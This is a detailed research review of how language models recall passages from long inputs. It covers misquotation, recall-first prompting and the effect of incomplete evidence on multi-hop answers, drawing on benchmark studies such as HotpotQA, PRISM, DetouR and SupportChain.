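Current models rarely need such correction when the input is clear. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the only source in their prompt 94 to 100 percent of the time.

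### Altered versions of familiar text

The hardest text to copy faithfully is a familiar one with a small change, such as a standard contract clause with one word replaced. A model that relies on memory will change the word back. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports two tests of this. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a well-known saying with a different word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". In Resisting Correction, it has to repeat a sentence exactly, including its faults, which *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes as spelling mistakes or switched words in famous quotes.

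In most of the model families tested on Memo Trap, larger models gave the familiar ending more often than smaller models. A larger model has memorized more sayings, so it can complete more of them from memory. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on some tasks of this type improved again in still larger models, possibly because they could ignore the familiar version and follow the instruction.

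Reasoning models have mostly continued this improvement. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got better at repeating faulty sentences when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models also improved, but Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These tests use single sentences, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would alter a clause deep inside a long contract.

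When a document contradicts what a model knows, the model's wrong answers usually don't repeat the memorized facts. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real entities in documents with fictitious ones, which lowered accuracy. A model reciting from memory would give wrong answers that match the original documents. For GPT-OSS 20B, only 2.2 percent of 429 wrong answers to reasoning questions matched, and 1.0 percent of 80 wrong answers to fact-extraction questions. Familiar entities evidently help a model reason about a text, and without them it makes more mistakes of other kinds.

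Command-R's invented claim that the Siri Remote works with Front Row fits this pattern. The remote never worked with Front Row, so the model can't have recalled this as a fact. It more likely combined two associations, one between Apple remotes and Front Row and the other between the words "Siri" and "Remote" in the text it had just copied.

### Which errors the mechanisms explain

Competition for attention is a good explanation for why models recall the wrong passage. The softmax formula predicts that text resembling the target will take attention weight from it, and measurements by Gao and colleagues match this prediction. Wu, Wang and colleagues also saw retrieval heads attend to the wrong place when a model gave an irrelevant passage. Semantic reversal under RoPE could contribute, but nobody has yet traced a wrongly recalled passage to it.

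The masking experiments come closest to explaining what causes unsupported content. When researchers switch off retrieval heads, models write fluent sentences that the input does not contain, probably because the feed-forward networks then have more influence on what comes next. It is still unclear why retrieval would fail in an intact model. All of this evidence is from open models, most of them released in 2024 or earlier.

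Rewording needs less explanation, because a model that can copy when told to has not failed at copying when it paraphrases. GPT-5.4 quoted far more exactly in the clinical study, which demanded exact wording, than in Chen and Ou's interviews, which did not. The mechanisms apply to the smaller number of changes that remain under a strict instruction, such as when another token scores slightly higher than the correct one or the model fixes a typo without saying so. They also apply to exact-copy tests on repetitive strings, which even frontier models often fail. Such failures should matter most for tables, code and near-identical clauses.

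Omissions are the least well explained errors. Dilution can make a model miss a sentence, inactive heads can make it leave out a phrase, and it can stop copying too early. But in almost all of these experiments, the question or instruction identifies the text to copy. In the Apple Remote question, the model first has to work out that it needs a sentence about controlling Front Row, even though Front Row isn't mentioned in the question. If the model doesn't work that out, it will leave the sentence out even if every retrieval head works perfectly.

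## Whether asking for passages first improves the answer

A model can make many errors in a recall step and still answer better than it would without the step. Researchers test this by giving a model the same questions with and without a recall step and scoring only the final answers. In most of these comparisons, the recall step improved answers when the input was long, but the gains varied widely, and in some tests the models did worse with it.

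### Four prompts on one model

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested four prompts on Command-R, using padded questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. They compared a direct-answer prompt, the two-stage and quotes-first recall prompts, and System 2 Attention, in which the model rewrites the input and answers only from the rewritten version.

| Command-R, exact match score (%) | HotpotQA, 4K | HotpotQA, 128K | HotpotQA, overall | SQuAD, 4K | SQuAD, 128K | SQuAD, overall |
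|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51.6 | 34.3 | 45.9 | 65.6 | 49.6 | 59.4 |
| Two-stage recall | 58.8 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 53.1 |
| Quotes first | 53.4 | 32.8 | 46.0 | 63.6 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Rewritten context | 43.0 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

On HotpotQA, the two-stage prompt raised Command-R's overall score by 7.4 points, almost to the 54.8 percent that GPT-4 reached when it answered directly. Command-R improved even though about three in five of the sentences it listed had no match in the input. The gain was largest, 10.5 points, at a length of 128K, where the lists contained the smallest share of gold facts. So the quality of the list, at least as a matching program measures it, does not predict how much the recall step helps.

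On SQuAD, where one sentence is enough to answer each question, the same prompt lowered the score by 6.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the model recalled too much. Across both datasets, it listed an average of 7.5 sentences with the two-stage prompt and 2.2 with the quotes-first prompt. Two quotes often can't cover all the gold facts for a HotpotQA question, but seven or eight sentences are mostly surplus for a SQuAD question, and any extra sentence can mislead the model.

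This fits the ranking of the two recall prompts, since the prompt with longer lists did better on HotpotQA and the one with shorter lists did better on SQuAD. It does not explain why the quotes-first prompt, with its short lists, also scored below the direct answer on SQuAD, or why the two-stage prompt lowered the score by 11.4 points at 16K but only 0.4 at 128K.

The two-stage prompt also puts the question both before and after the documents, while the other three put it only after. A model can use only earlier text when it processes a token, so only the two-stage prompt let Command-R use the question while processing the documents. It was also the only prompt that clearly beat the direct answer on HotpotQA. Part of the gain may therefore come from stating the question early rather than from the list.

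The worked example in the quotes-first prompt puts a citation mark after the answer, and exact-match scoring would mark an answer in that format wrong unless the scoring program removed the mark. The System 2 Attention prompt was written to strip a user's opinions from a question, so its instructions specify "unbiased" text rather than relevant passages. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can answer from a good list of passages without the document.

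### Answering from the recitation alone

Du and colleagues, who had found that length lowers accuracy even when a model can recite all the evidence, removed the document more carefully. In the first pass, the model reads all the documents and copies out the full text of the most relevant ones. In the second pass, it gets only those copies and the question. For a HotpotQA question about what type of film *500 Years Later* and *Manson* both are, the model copied the two articles on these films and then answered "Documentary film".

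This two-pass prompt was compared with direct answers on RULER's padded versions of HotpotQA and SQuAD. The question came after the documents in both conditions, so its position can't explain the difference.

| GPT-4o, accuracy (%) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, direct | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| HotpotQA, two-pass | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
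| SQuAD, direct | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| SQuAD, two-pass | 92.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.2 |

The two-pass prompt gained 2 to 4 points on HotpotQA and 0 to 2.6 on SQuAD. These differences are small and come from a single run. With RULER's usual 500 questions, the largest gain amounts to 20 more correct answers. However, scores were higher with the two-pass prompt at nearly every context length.

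With the two-pass prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 74.0 percent at 8K to 65.4 percent at 128K. The second prompt is short however long the original input is, so most of this drop probably came from the first pass, when the model failed to copy a document it needed.

Mistral-7B gained far more from reciting first on school maths problems padded with essays. With 26,250 tokens of filler, it solved 35.5 percent directly and 66.7 percent when it recited the problem in one pass and solved it in a second. The evidence was a single labeled block at the start of the input, which made it easy to find and copy. Reciting the problem also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent with no filler, so five or six points of the gain may be unrelated to length.

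Du and colleagues left open models out of the RULER comparison because failed retrieval made those models score lower than when they answered directly. They write that the method requires perfect retrieval, which is already hard to achieve in many real tasks. They give no figures for the open models, so the size of the drop is unknown. The published gains are for cases where retrieval was likely to succeed.

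### Recalling page numbers

Agrawal and colleagues had the model name up to five numbered pages, each a single passage, instead of copying out text. The model then answered from those pages alone. The table compares this method with answering directly on inputs of 80,000 tokens. The PubMed questions are about recent medical abstracts, and those in Natural Questions come from Google searches.

| Accuracy at 80K (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, direct | GPT-4 Turbo, page numbers | Claude 2.1, direct | Claude 2.1, page numbers |
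|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.4 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| SQuAD | 72.0 | 88.7 | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| PubMed | 66.0 | 89.8 | 75.1 | 94.7 |
| Natural Questions | 48.9 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 42.2 |

The average gain is about 12 points. The 16-point gain in Agrawal and colleagues' abstract also includes the effect of repeating the instructions every 10,000 tokens. Repeating the instructions alone raised HotpotQA scores by 4.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.8 for Claude 2.1, which makes it more plausible that Command-R benefited from the early question in the two-stage prompt.

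Unlike Command-R, both models improved on SQuAD, so a recall step does not always harm answers to single-fact questions. They could not misquote, and they also had more to gain because long inputs had badly hurt their direct answers. When asked directly, GPT-4 Turbo answered 96 percent of the SQuAD questions correctly at 10,000 tokens and 72 percent at 80,000. At 20,000 tokens, where it still scored 94 percent directly, the combined method scored the same.

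Finding the right page was also easier than answering the question. On SQuAD inputs of 40,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo named the right page 87.6 percent of the time, but it answered only 53.6 percent of questions correctly when asked for just the answer. When the prompt also asked for the page containing the answer, accuracy rose to 70.0 percent. The direct prompts in the table include this request, so they already contain a small recall step, and the comparison may understate how much recall helps.

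Multi-hop questions are harder for this method because the model has to select every page in the chain. When Agrawal and colleagues split the 80,000 tokens into chunks of 10,000 and had GPT-4 Turbo select up to five pages from each, it scored 78.0 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 56.4 percent when it selected from the whole input. The final step was the same, so the difference came from which pages were selected. Chunking takes nine calls to the model instead of two, and it allows up to 40 pages instead of five, which also makes it easier to include the right ones.

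### Keeping or removing the document

A model can make up for an omission or check a misquoted sentence only while the document is still in its context. Even then, it may not fix the error, as the Apple Remote example shows.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, using summaries instead of copied passages. They gave Qwen3.5-Flash, an Alibaba model, questions on documents of about 15,000 tokens. Some inputs included a summary that either Qwen or Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for that question.

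| Input to Qwen3.5-Flash | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Document only | 72.6 |
| Document and its own 140-token summary | 69.3 |
| Document and its own 600-token summary | 77.8 |
| Document and its own 1,040-token summary | 85.9 |
| Claude's 460-token summary only | 93.0 |
| Document and Claude's summary | 96.7 |

Removing the document lowered accuracy by 3.7 points even when the summary was very good. The shortest summary lowered accuracy although the document was still available, which suggests that Qwen sometimes relied on an incomplete summary instead of the document. A very short list of passages could lower accuracy in the same way.

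The large gains are harder to apply to a recall step. Neither model saw the reference answer, but either could have worked out the answer and put it in the summary. The scores with Claude's summaries may therefore reflect Claude's ability to answer the questions as much as the benefit of a shorter text.

### What Anthropic advises

Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts of long documents before it carries out the task, with the documents placed above the question. The guide says quoting helps the model focus on those parts and ignore the rest, but it gives no figures for the effect.

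Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) reports a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions about inputs of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens, made by joining random sections of a government document. Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, did better in every direct comparison when it first wrote relevant quotes in a scratchpad. Combining quotes with worked examples could lower its accuracy when the answer was at the very end of the document. For the larger Claude 2, that combination raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.1 percent. Each question concerned one section, so the test does not cover answers that combine facts from different places.

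A second test showed a much larger gain, but probably not because retrieval improved. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* describes a test in which a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park was hidden among Paul Graham's essays, in a context of up to 200,000 tokens. Claude 2.1 scored 27 percent when asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, often replying that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic then began the model's response with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose to 98 percent.

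Anthropic says Claude 2.1 was reluctant to base an answer on a sentence that looked out of place because it had been trained not to make unsupported claims. In a similar test with a made-up holiday inserted into an appropriations bill, the model mentioned the holiday but would not treat it as real. Even without the special opening, it correctly answered a question about an original sentence from the essays, wherever that sentence appeared. The opening therefore seems to have changed the model's willingness to answer more than its ability to find the text.

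However, the opening carries a risk because it commits the model to presenting a sentence even if the document has no relevant one, as in Roig's trap questions. As a safeguard, *Long context window tips*, an earlier Anthropic guide, suggested asking Claude to find relevant quotes first and to answer only if it found some. Nobody can repeat the 2023 test in its original form on the newest models because, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of the final response.

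### Comparisons on newer models

In the broadest recent comparison, Banerjee and colleagues asked models for either the answer alone or the supporting line numbers followed by the answer. On their easier test, with two facts hidden among unrelated sentences, asking for line numbers made no measurable difference because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were nearly perfect without it.

On the harder test, where the question shares few words with the hidden sentence, the effect of asking for passages first depended on the model. The Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GLM-5.2 gained up to 16 points and a small Nemotron model gained 3 to 12, while GPT-OSS-120B did not improve. The test used 16 placements of the hidden sentence at each length, with an easier and a harder question for each, so a gain of 19 points is only about six additional correct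 answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on real news articles. It scored 82 percent when asked for line numbers and 68 percent when asked only for the answer, a difference of seven correct answers out of 50. In the harder test, the prompt with line numbers also includes instructions to use only the context and to answer "NA" if the context is not enough, so any of these instructions could have helped.

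Reasoning models may already recall relevant passages without being told to. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count matching records in inputs of about 10,000 tokens. With thinking on, the researchers saw a process in which the model retrieves an item, updates its count and reads off the result. They found further evidence of this process when they turned thinking off and told the models to list the records as bullet points. If a model already does this in its reasoning, an instruction to list passages should help less. It might still help by moving the retrieval earlier, since Whitecross and Rahimi found that small models looked up values much less accurately after reasoning.

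For multi-hop questions, the model may also need to connect the passages it lists. Xia and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out evidence, then a summary of how it fits together, and then the answer. It averaged 32.6 points over seven long-context tasks. When they hid the summary from the model as it answered, the average fell to 24.1, little better than the 22.3 it scored with neither step. Hiding the evidence but keeping the summary gave 28.4. Because the model was trained with both parts, hiding one may lower the score more than never asking for it would. The summary was also based on the evidence, so the 28.4 still partly reflects the recall step.

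### How complete the list has to be

A simple calculation shows when a recall step pays. Let d be the accuracy of direct answers, a the accuracy after a complete list, b the accuracy after an incomplete one, and r the share of questions for which the model writes a complete list. As long as a is greater than b, the recall step helps when

r > (d − b) / (a − b)

For Mistral on the padded maths problems, d was 35.5 percent. If we take a as 76.2 percent, its score when it recited the problem without filler, and assume that it never solves a problem it failed to recite, r has to exceed about 47 percent, so reciting first would raise Mistral's score even if it failed to recite half of the problems.

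A model that answers well directly has much less room for error when it lists passages first. GPT-4o scored 63.2 percent on HotpotQA at 128K when it answered directly. Suppose that, with the document removed, it would score 75 percent from a complete list of passages and 20 percent from an incomplete one. It would then need complete lists for 79 percent of the questions to match its direct score. At 4K, where it scored 71.2 percent directly, it would need them for 93 percent.

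Leaving the document in view should raise b, because the model can fill some of the gaps, but it may also lower a, because the input is still long. If b rose to 50 percent and a fell to 70 percent, GPT-4o at 128K would need complete lists for 66 percent of the questions instead of 79 percent. Keeping the document is therefore the safer choice for a model that often misses passages. Removing it makes more sense for a model that reliably finds everything it needs but reasons poorly over long inputs.

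Extra sentences also lower a, which is a reason to ask for a short list when one fact is enough. For a multi-hop question, a short list can force the model to leave out a gold fact, so the prompt should allow more passages than the expected number of steps. If the model copies badly, page numbers are better than copied text, provided a program then gives the model the original pages. A recall step can hardly improve accuracy when direct answers are already nearly perfect, as they were for GPT-5 on the easier test of Banerjee and colleagues, but it still helps a reader find which lines to check.

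## How often bad evidence leads to a wrong answer in multi-hop questions

Whether a recall step helps depends on how often a model answers correctly from a complete list of passages and how often it does so from an incomplete one. Several recent studies of multi-hop questions can be used to estimate both rates. Most of them use a search system to find the passages, so their figures need some adjustment before they apply to a recall step.

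### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A statement such as "80 percent of the wrong answers had bad evidence" can easily be taken for a different claim. Three quantities need to be kept apart:

- the share of wrong answers that had bad evidence
- the chance of a wrong answer when the evidence is bad
- the share of wrong answers that bad evidence caused, meaning the answers that would have been right with good evidence

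Researchers can get the first two by counting. To measure causes, they have to give the model better evidence for the same questions and see which answers change.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, gave 82 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue to Qwen2.5-7B and let it search Wikipedia as it reasoned. A program then checked the reasoning for evidence gaps, which are steps whose claim does not follow from the passages found so far.

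| Number of questions | Evidence gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 56 | 13 | 69 |
| Right answer | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 68 | 14 | 82 |

Of the 69 wrong answers, 56 (81 percent) had a gap, but so did 12 of the 13 right answers, so the 81 percent does not prove that gaps cause errors. Answers with a gap were wrong 82 percent of the time (56 of 68), and answers without one were wrong 93 percent of the time (13 of 14).

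A common way to estimate the share of errors that bad evidence caused is

(P(wrong) − P(wrong | good evidence)) / P(wrong)

For these 82 questions, the fraction of wrong answers that would disappear if questions with bad evidence had the same error rate as the others is (0.841 − 0.929) / 0.841, or about −10 percent. A negative value would suggest that gaps in the evidence prevented errors, but the sample is too small for that conclusion. Only 14 answers had no gap, and if two more of them had been right, their error rate would have fallen to 79 percent, below the rate for answers with a gap.

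The checker is also unreliable. On 181 steps that people had labeled, it had a balanced accuracy of 60.6 percent, where guessing gives 50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real gaps a checker flags and the share of sound steps it passes. Ji and colleagues inspected the checker's mistakes and found that it had missed several cases where the evidence was too coarse, such as a passage that gave only a year when the question asked for a date of birth. It also raised false alarms on comparison questions, because their conclusions depended on two passages and it tested them against only one at a time.

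### Quotes and answers scored in the same runs

In a larger test, *SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) scored both the quotes and the answers for thousands of questions. Qwen3.5-9B split each question into single-hop questions and answered them in order. For each hop, a search system supplied eight passages, and the model had to copy one sentence from them and give a short answer based on it. The model then answered the whole question using five of the passages and its notes on the hops.

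Gu scored the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Each dataset had 1,000 questions.

| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every hop answered and every quote verbatim (%) | 88.6 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| F1 on these questions | 64.4 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| F1 on the other questions | 23.8 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| F1 overall | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |

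Most of the F1 points the model lost came from questions where every quote was genuine. On MuSiQue, answers were much worse when a quote failed the check or the model left a hop unanswered, but this happened on only 114 of the 1,000 questions. If those questions had scored as well as the rest, overall F1 would have risen by 4.6 points, or 11 percent of the points the model lost. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, it would have risen by about half a point.

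The table does not isolate the harm from misquoting, because it groups misquoted sentences with unanswered hops. A model is also more likely to leave a hop unanswered when the question is hard, so it would have answered some of these questions incorrectly even with perfect quotes.

### Right answers from incomplete lists

Li and colleagues scored both the sentences Command-R recalled and the answers it gave on padded HotpotQA questions. They published only averages, but these are enough to put a bound on how often bad evidence led to a wrong answer. With the two-stage prompt, evidence recall was 34.1 percent and the exact match score was 53.3 percent.

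The list contained every gold fact for at most 34.1 percent of the questions, because each of those questions has an evidence recall of 100 percent and the average over all questions was 34.1 percent. Even if Command-R answered all of those questions correctly, it must have answered at least another 19.2 percent of the questions correctly with an incomplete list. The same calculation gives at least 31 percent for inputs of 4,000 tokens and at least 22 percent for inputs of 128,000.

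This assumes that Li and colleagues calculated recall for each question and then averaged the results. If they instead pooled all the gold facts, questions with few facts would count for less, and more lists could be complete. For example, if the average question has 2.5 gold facts and every complete list belongs to a question with two, f could be as high as 0.341 × 2.5 / 2, or 43 percent, and the bound would fall to about 11 in 100.

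Command-R could have answered correctly despite an incomplete list for several reasons. It may have paraphrased a gold fact that the matching program didn't recognize. It could have used a sentence it hadn't listed, since the document was still in its context. It may have known the answer from training, since HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, or guessed it, which is easy when a question offers a choice of two names. Some of the missing gold facts were probably unnecessary. It isn't possible to tell from the averages which of these explanations is right.

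*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) tests a system that uses GPT-4o to split a question into smaller ones, choose relevant text from the passages supplied with the question, and look again for anything it missed. The model then has to answer from the chosen text alone. The passages all come from the dataset, ten per question for HotpotQA and 20 for MuSiQue, so choosing text is much like a recall step on a short input.

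When the chosen text lacked at least one piece of gold evidence, GPT-4o still answered correctly 43 percent of the time on HotpotQA, 24 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15 percent on MuSiQue. The low figure for MuSiQue makes sense because its questions were designed to prevent shortcuts. The high figure for HotpotQA partly reflects how the dataset defines gold evidence. The HotpotQA selections covered 91 percent of the gold passages, but only about half of the selections were complete. Since each question has two gold passages, completeness must have been judged by individual sentences, and the answer may not have needed a missing sentence.

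These rates can go into the break-even formula for a recall step. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4o scored 43 percent when it answered from all the passages, 69 percent from a complete selection and 24 percent from an incomplete one. Selecting passages first therefore raises accuracy if the selection is complete for more than about 42 percent of the questions, and it was complete for 54 percent. On HotpotQA, where incomplete selections did much less harm, the threshold was 7 percent. The formula treats questions with complete selections as equally hard as those with incomplete ones, which they probably weren't.

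### Wrong answers from complete evidence

Many wrong answers to multi-hop questions occur even though the evidence is complete. Nahid and Rafiei report that this was the case for 37 percent of wrong answers on HotpotQA, 33 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53 percent on MuSiQue.

The paper also has an example of this confusion between quantities, because its text and a table caption describe the same percentages differently. In the caption, they are the share of questions with complete evidence that GPT-4o got wrong. In the text, they are the share of wrong answers where the evidence was complete, and the counts support this description. GPT-4o answered 229 of the 500 HotpotQA questions wrongly, and 85 of 229 is 37.1 percent. The remaining counts then come out as whole numbers too, including 249 questions with complete evidence. The figure for the caption's description should therefore be 85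 of 249, or 34 percent.

*DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorted wrong answers by cause for four search agents, language models that choose their own searches as they go. The agents worked on 1,500 questions from each of two datasets, and Qwen2.5-7B then answered from ten of the passages they had found. Either the agent never found a gold page, the program dropped one before the answering stage, or the model had every gold page and still answered wrongly. The model had every gold page in 57 percent of the wrong answers on HotpotQA and 55 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Dropped pages accounted for less than 2 percent on either dataset.

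Both papers also report the score when the answering model received only the gold evidence. Only the evidence changes, while the questions and the model stay the same, so the comparison tests how the evidence affects the score. The table combines the two papers' results. Most of its figures are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives the net fall in the number of wrong answers when gold evidence replaced the evidence the system had found.

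| Percent | Wrong answers with incomplete evidence | Wrong when incomplete | Wrong when complete | Fall in wrong answers with gold evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, HotpotQA | 63 | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| PRISM, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67 | 76 | 31 | 25 |
| PRISM, MuSiQue | 46 | 85 | 59 | 11 |
| DetouR, HotpotQA | 43 | 80 | 49 | 27 |
| DetouR, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45 | 84 | 56 | 22 |

On HotpotQA, 63 percent of GPT-4o's wrong answers had incomplete evidence, but supplying perfect evidence reduced the number of wrong answers by only 23 percent. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o was wrong 85 percent of the time when its evidence was incomplete, but perfect evidence removed only about one error in nine because GPT-4o still got most of these questions wrong.

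The last column is a net figure. Some right answers probably became wrong when the evidence changed, so perfect evidence corrected at least as many errors as the table shows. Besides filling gaps, perfect evidence also helped by removing irrelevant passages. Removing them matters more for DetouR, where a typical context contained two or more gold pages and seven or eight others.

Exact match scoring inflates the share of errors that seem to come from reading the evidence. Given only the gold evidence, GPT-4o exactly matched the reference answer on 64.8 percent of the HotpotQA questions, but its F1 was 77.8. In the SupportChain tests, Gu found that most of the answers marked wrong for one type of 2WikiMultiHopQA question were right in content, such as "Filipino" where the reference has "Philippines", so better evidence would not have corrected them.

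### What happens when the evidence improves

DetouR achieves a more modest improvement by replacing an agent's repeated searches with searches for pages that earlier results link to. It then uses the links between pages to decide which pages to keep. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 59.3 to 70.4 percent and the exact match score from 31.6 to 35.6. On HotpotQA, complete evidence rose from 60.2 to 70.4 percent and the score from 40.6 to 42.0.

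For every ten additional questions with complete evidence, the model gave 3.6 more right answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.4 more on HotpotQA. Comparing questions that had complete evidence with those that did not would have given an estimate of about three more right answers on both datasets. The smaller gain on HotpotQA would make sense if questions with hard-to-find evidence are also harder to answer. The system also changed the order of the passages, which may have contributed to the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

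With a stronger search engine, the share of complete contexts on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 83.2 to 86.3 percent, but the exact match score did not improve. Chen and colleagues examined an earlier version of this test in which the score had fallen. Among questions whose evidence was already complete, 71 answers had changed from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. The system had moved pages about similarly named subjects to the front, such as a 1951 film called *Iron Man* when the question was about *The Iron Man*. Restoring the passages' previous order reversed 53 of the 71 losses. A small model can therefore answer incorrectly even with a complete set of passages if the wrong one comes first.

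Changing the answering model had a larger effect than improving the evidence. With the evidence that DetouR selected, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-32B raised the exact match score from 35.6 to 50.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 42.0 to 49.2 on HotpotQA. A larger model is better at using evidence, but it has also memorized more Wikipedia facts in training, so some of this gain may not depend on the passages.

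### Why StepGap blames the search

Contrary to these accounts, Ji and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main cause of failure. They recorded the first gap in each chain that led to a wrong answer. In 79 percent of cases, it was irrelevant evidence, meaning passages that did not address what the step needed.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gaps were counted. The shares for each type of gap add up to about 100 percent, so they must cover only the 56 wrong answers in which the checker found a gap. Irrelevant evidence was the first gap in about 64 percent of all 69 wrong answers. Recording only the first gap also biases the count toward search errors, because a model has to look something up before it can reason about it, and later mistakes in the same chain aren't counted.

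The checker's rules can also cause a reasoning error to be counted as a search error. When the checker finds no quote supporting the final answer in the latest search results, it looks through the passages from earlier steps. If none of them establishes the answer, it records irrelevant evidence. But usually no passage establishes a wrong answer, even when the model had all the evidence it needed and reasoned badly.

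The systems also differ in how easy the evidence was to find. In StepGap, a 7-billion-parameter model searched all of Wikipedia and saw five passages per search, so many of its searches probably failed. In PRISM, GPT-4o chose from 10 or 20 passages that always included the right ones. The share of wrong answers that had bad evidence depends heavily on how often the evidence is bad, so one system's figure is a poor predictor of another's.

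SupportChain, for example, has good search results. Gu compared its hops with the correct breakdown of 500 MuSiQue questions and looked for the first hop that went wrong. In 5.2 percent of the questions, the search missed the passage needed for that hop. In 33.2 percent, or 166 questions, the search found the passage but the model didn't get the right answer from it. In 65 of these, the model used the right passage but gave a different answer, usually one that differed only in wording or level of detail. In 48, it took the answer from another passage. Most of the rest had a different number of hops than the correct breakdown or lacked an answer at some hop.

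### One error traced through the hops

One MuSiQue question in SupportChain asks whom the leader visiting the place Steven Spielberg's grandparents came from met on November 22. The reference answer is Pope John Paul II. The visiting leader was Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev.

At the first hop, the model quoted a sentence about Spielberg's paternal grandparents and correctly answered Ukraine. The second hop asked which leader was visiting Ukraine on November 22. The model chose a sentence about events on November 26, 1989, just before a meeting between the pope and Gorbachev. The sentence named both leaders, and the model took the pope to be the visitor. The third hop therefore asked whom the pope had met. The model used the same sentence and gave Gorbachev as the final answer.

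Every quote in this chain is genuine, so the fabrication rate is zero. The error is in the second hop, where the quoted sentence does not support the claim attached to it. The model reasoned correctly from that claim and so swapped the two men.

In another run, the planned question for the second hop was which leader was visiting Ukraine, with no date. This time the model quoted a sentence saying that demonstrations "coincided with a visit to Ukraine by Soviet President Gorbachev", and went on to the right answer. By a strict standard of support, this run also had bad evidence, because the quote for the last hop was the one about the meeting, which does not establish that the two men met on November 22.

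The prompt required the model to mark whether a quote states an answer or only suggests it. In the first run, the model marked the second hop as suggested, which was a warning that this step was uncertain. In the second run, only the last hop had this mark.

If the passages stay in the context, the model can correct such an error before it answers. When Gu removed the passages and kept only the notes on each hop, F1 fell by 4.9 points on MuSiQue, 2.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.4 on HotpotQA. Removing the notes but keeping the passages lowered F1 by 4.6 points on MuSiQue but raised it by 1.9 on HotpotQA, where the model's own intermediate answers hurt slightly more than they helped.

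### What applies to a recall step

In PRISM, DetouR, StepGap and SupportChain, a separate stage selects the passages that the answering model receives. Their error analyses distinguish between mistakes in choosing passages, which corresponds to p(z | q, c) in the equation from Li and colleagues, and mistakes in getting from those passages to an answer.

The results about that second step should apply fairly well to a recall prompt that removes the document before the model answers. In both cases, the model answers a question from a short text, and where the text came from doesn't affect how the model reads it. The results apply less well when the document stays in the context, because the model can then recover missing facts but has to reason over a long input.

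The rates of missing evidence do not apply to recall from a long context, because they depend on the search engine, the collection and the number of searches, and a recall step has none of these. PRISM is the closest match, but its inputs are short, and a model working through 100,000 tokens will probably miss more.

Most of this evidence concerns missing or irrelevant passages, not invented ones, because search systems return stored text. An invented sentence may do more damage than a missing one. When a fact is missing, the model may still guess correctly or decline to answer, whereas an invented fact can lead it to a specific wrong answer, as the sentence about the Siri Remote did. Comparing the two kinds of error requires outputs in which the model itself wrote the false statement.

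### The same question with true and false facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for knowledge learned in training. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 factual questions without any documents and sampled 100 outputs for each. The model reasoned before it answered, and it often listed related facts as it did so, such as the earlier kings of Nepal before naming the tenth.

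The researchers extracted these facts and removed any that gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with access to web search, then checked each fact separately. An output counted as clean if all its facts were true and as hallucinated if at least one was false.

| Right final answers (%) | Clean reasoning | Hallucinated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

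These pooled figures mix easy and hard questions. When a model has learned little about a subject, it tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared outputs for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated outputs, and plotted the share of right answers in the hallucinated group against the share in the clean group. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

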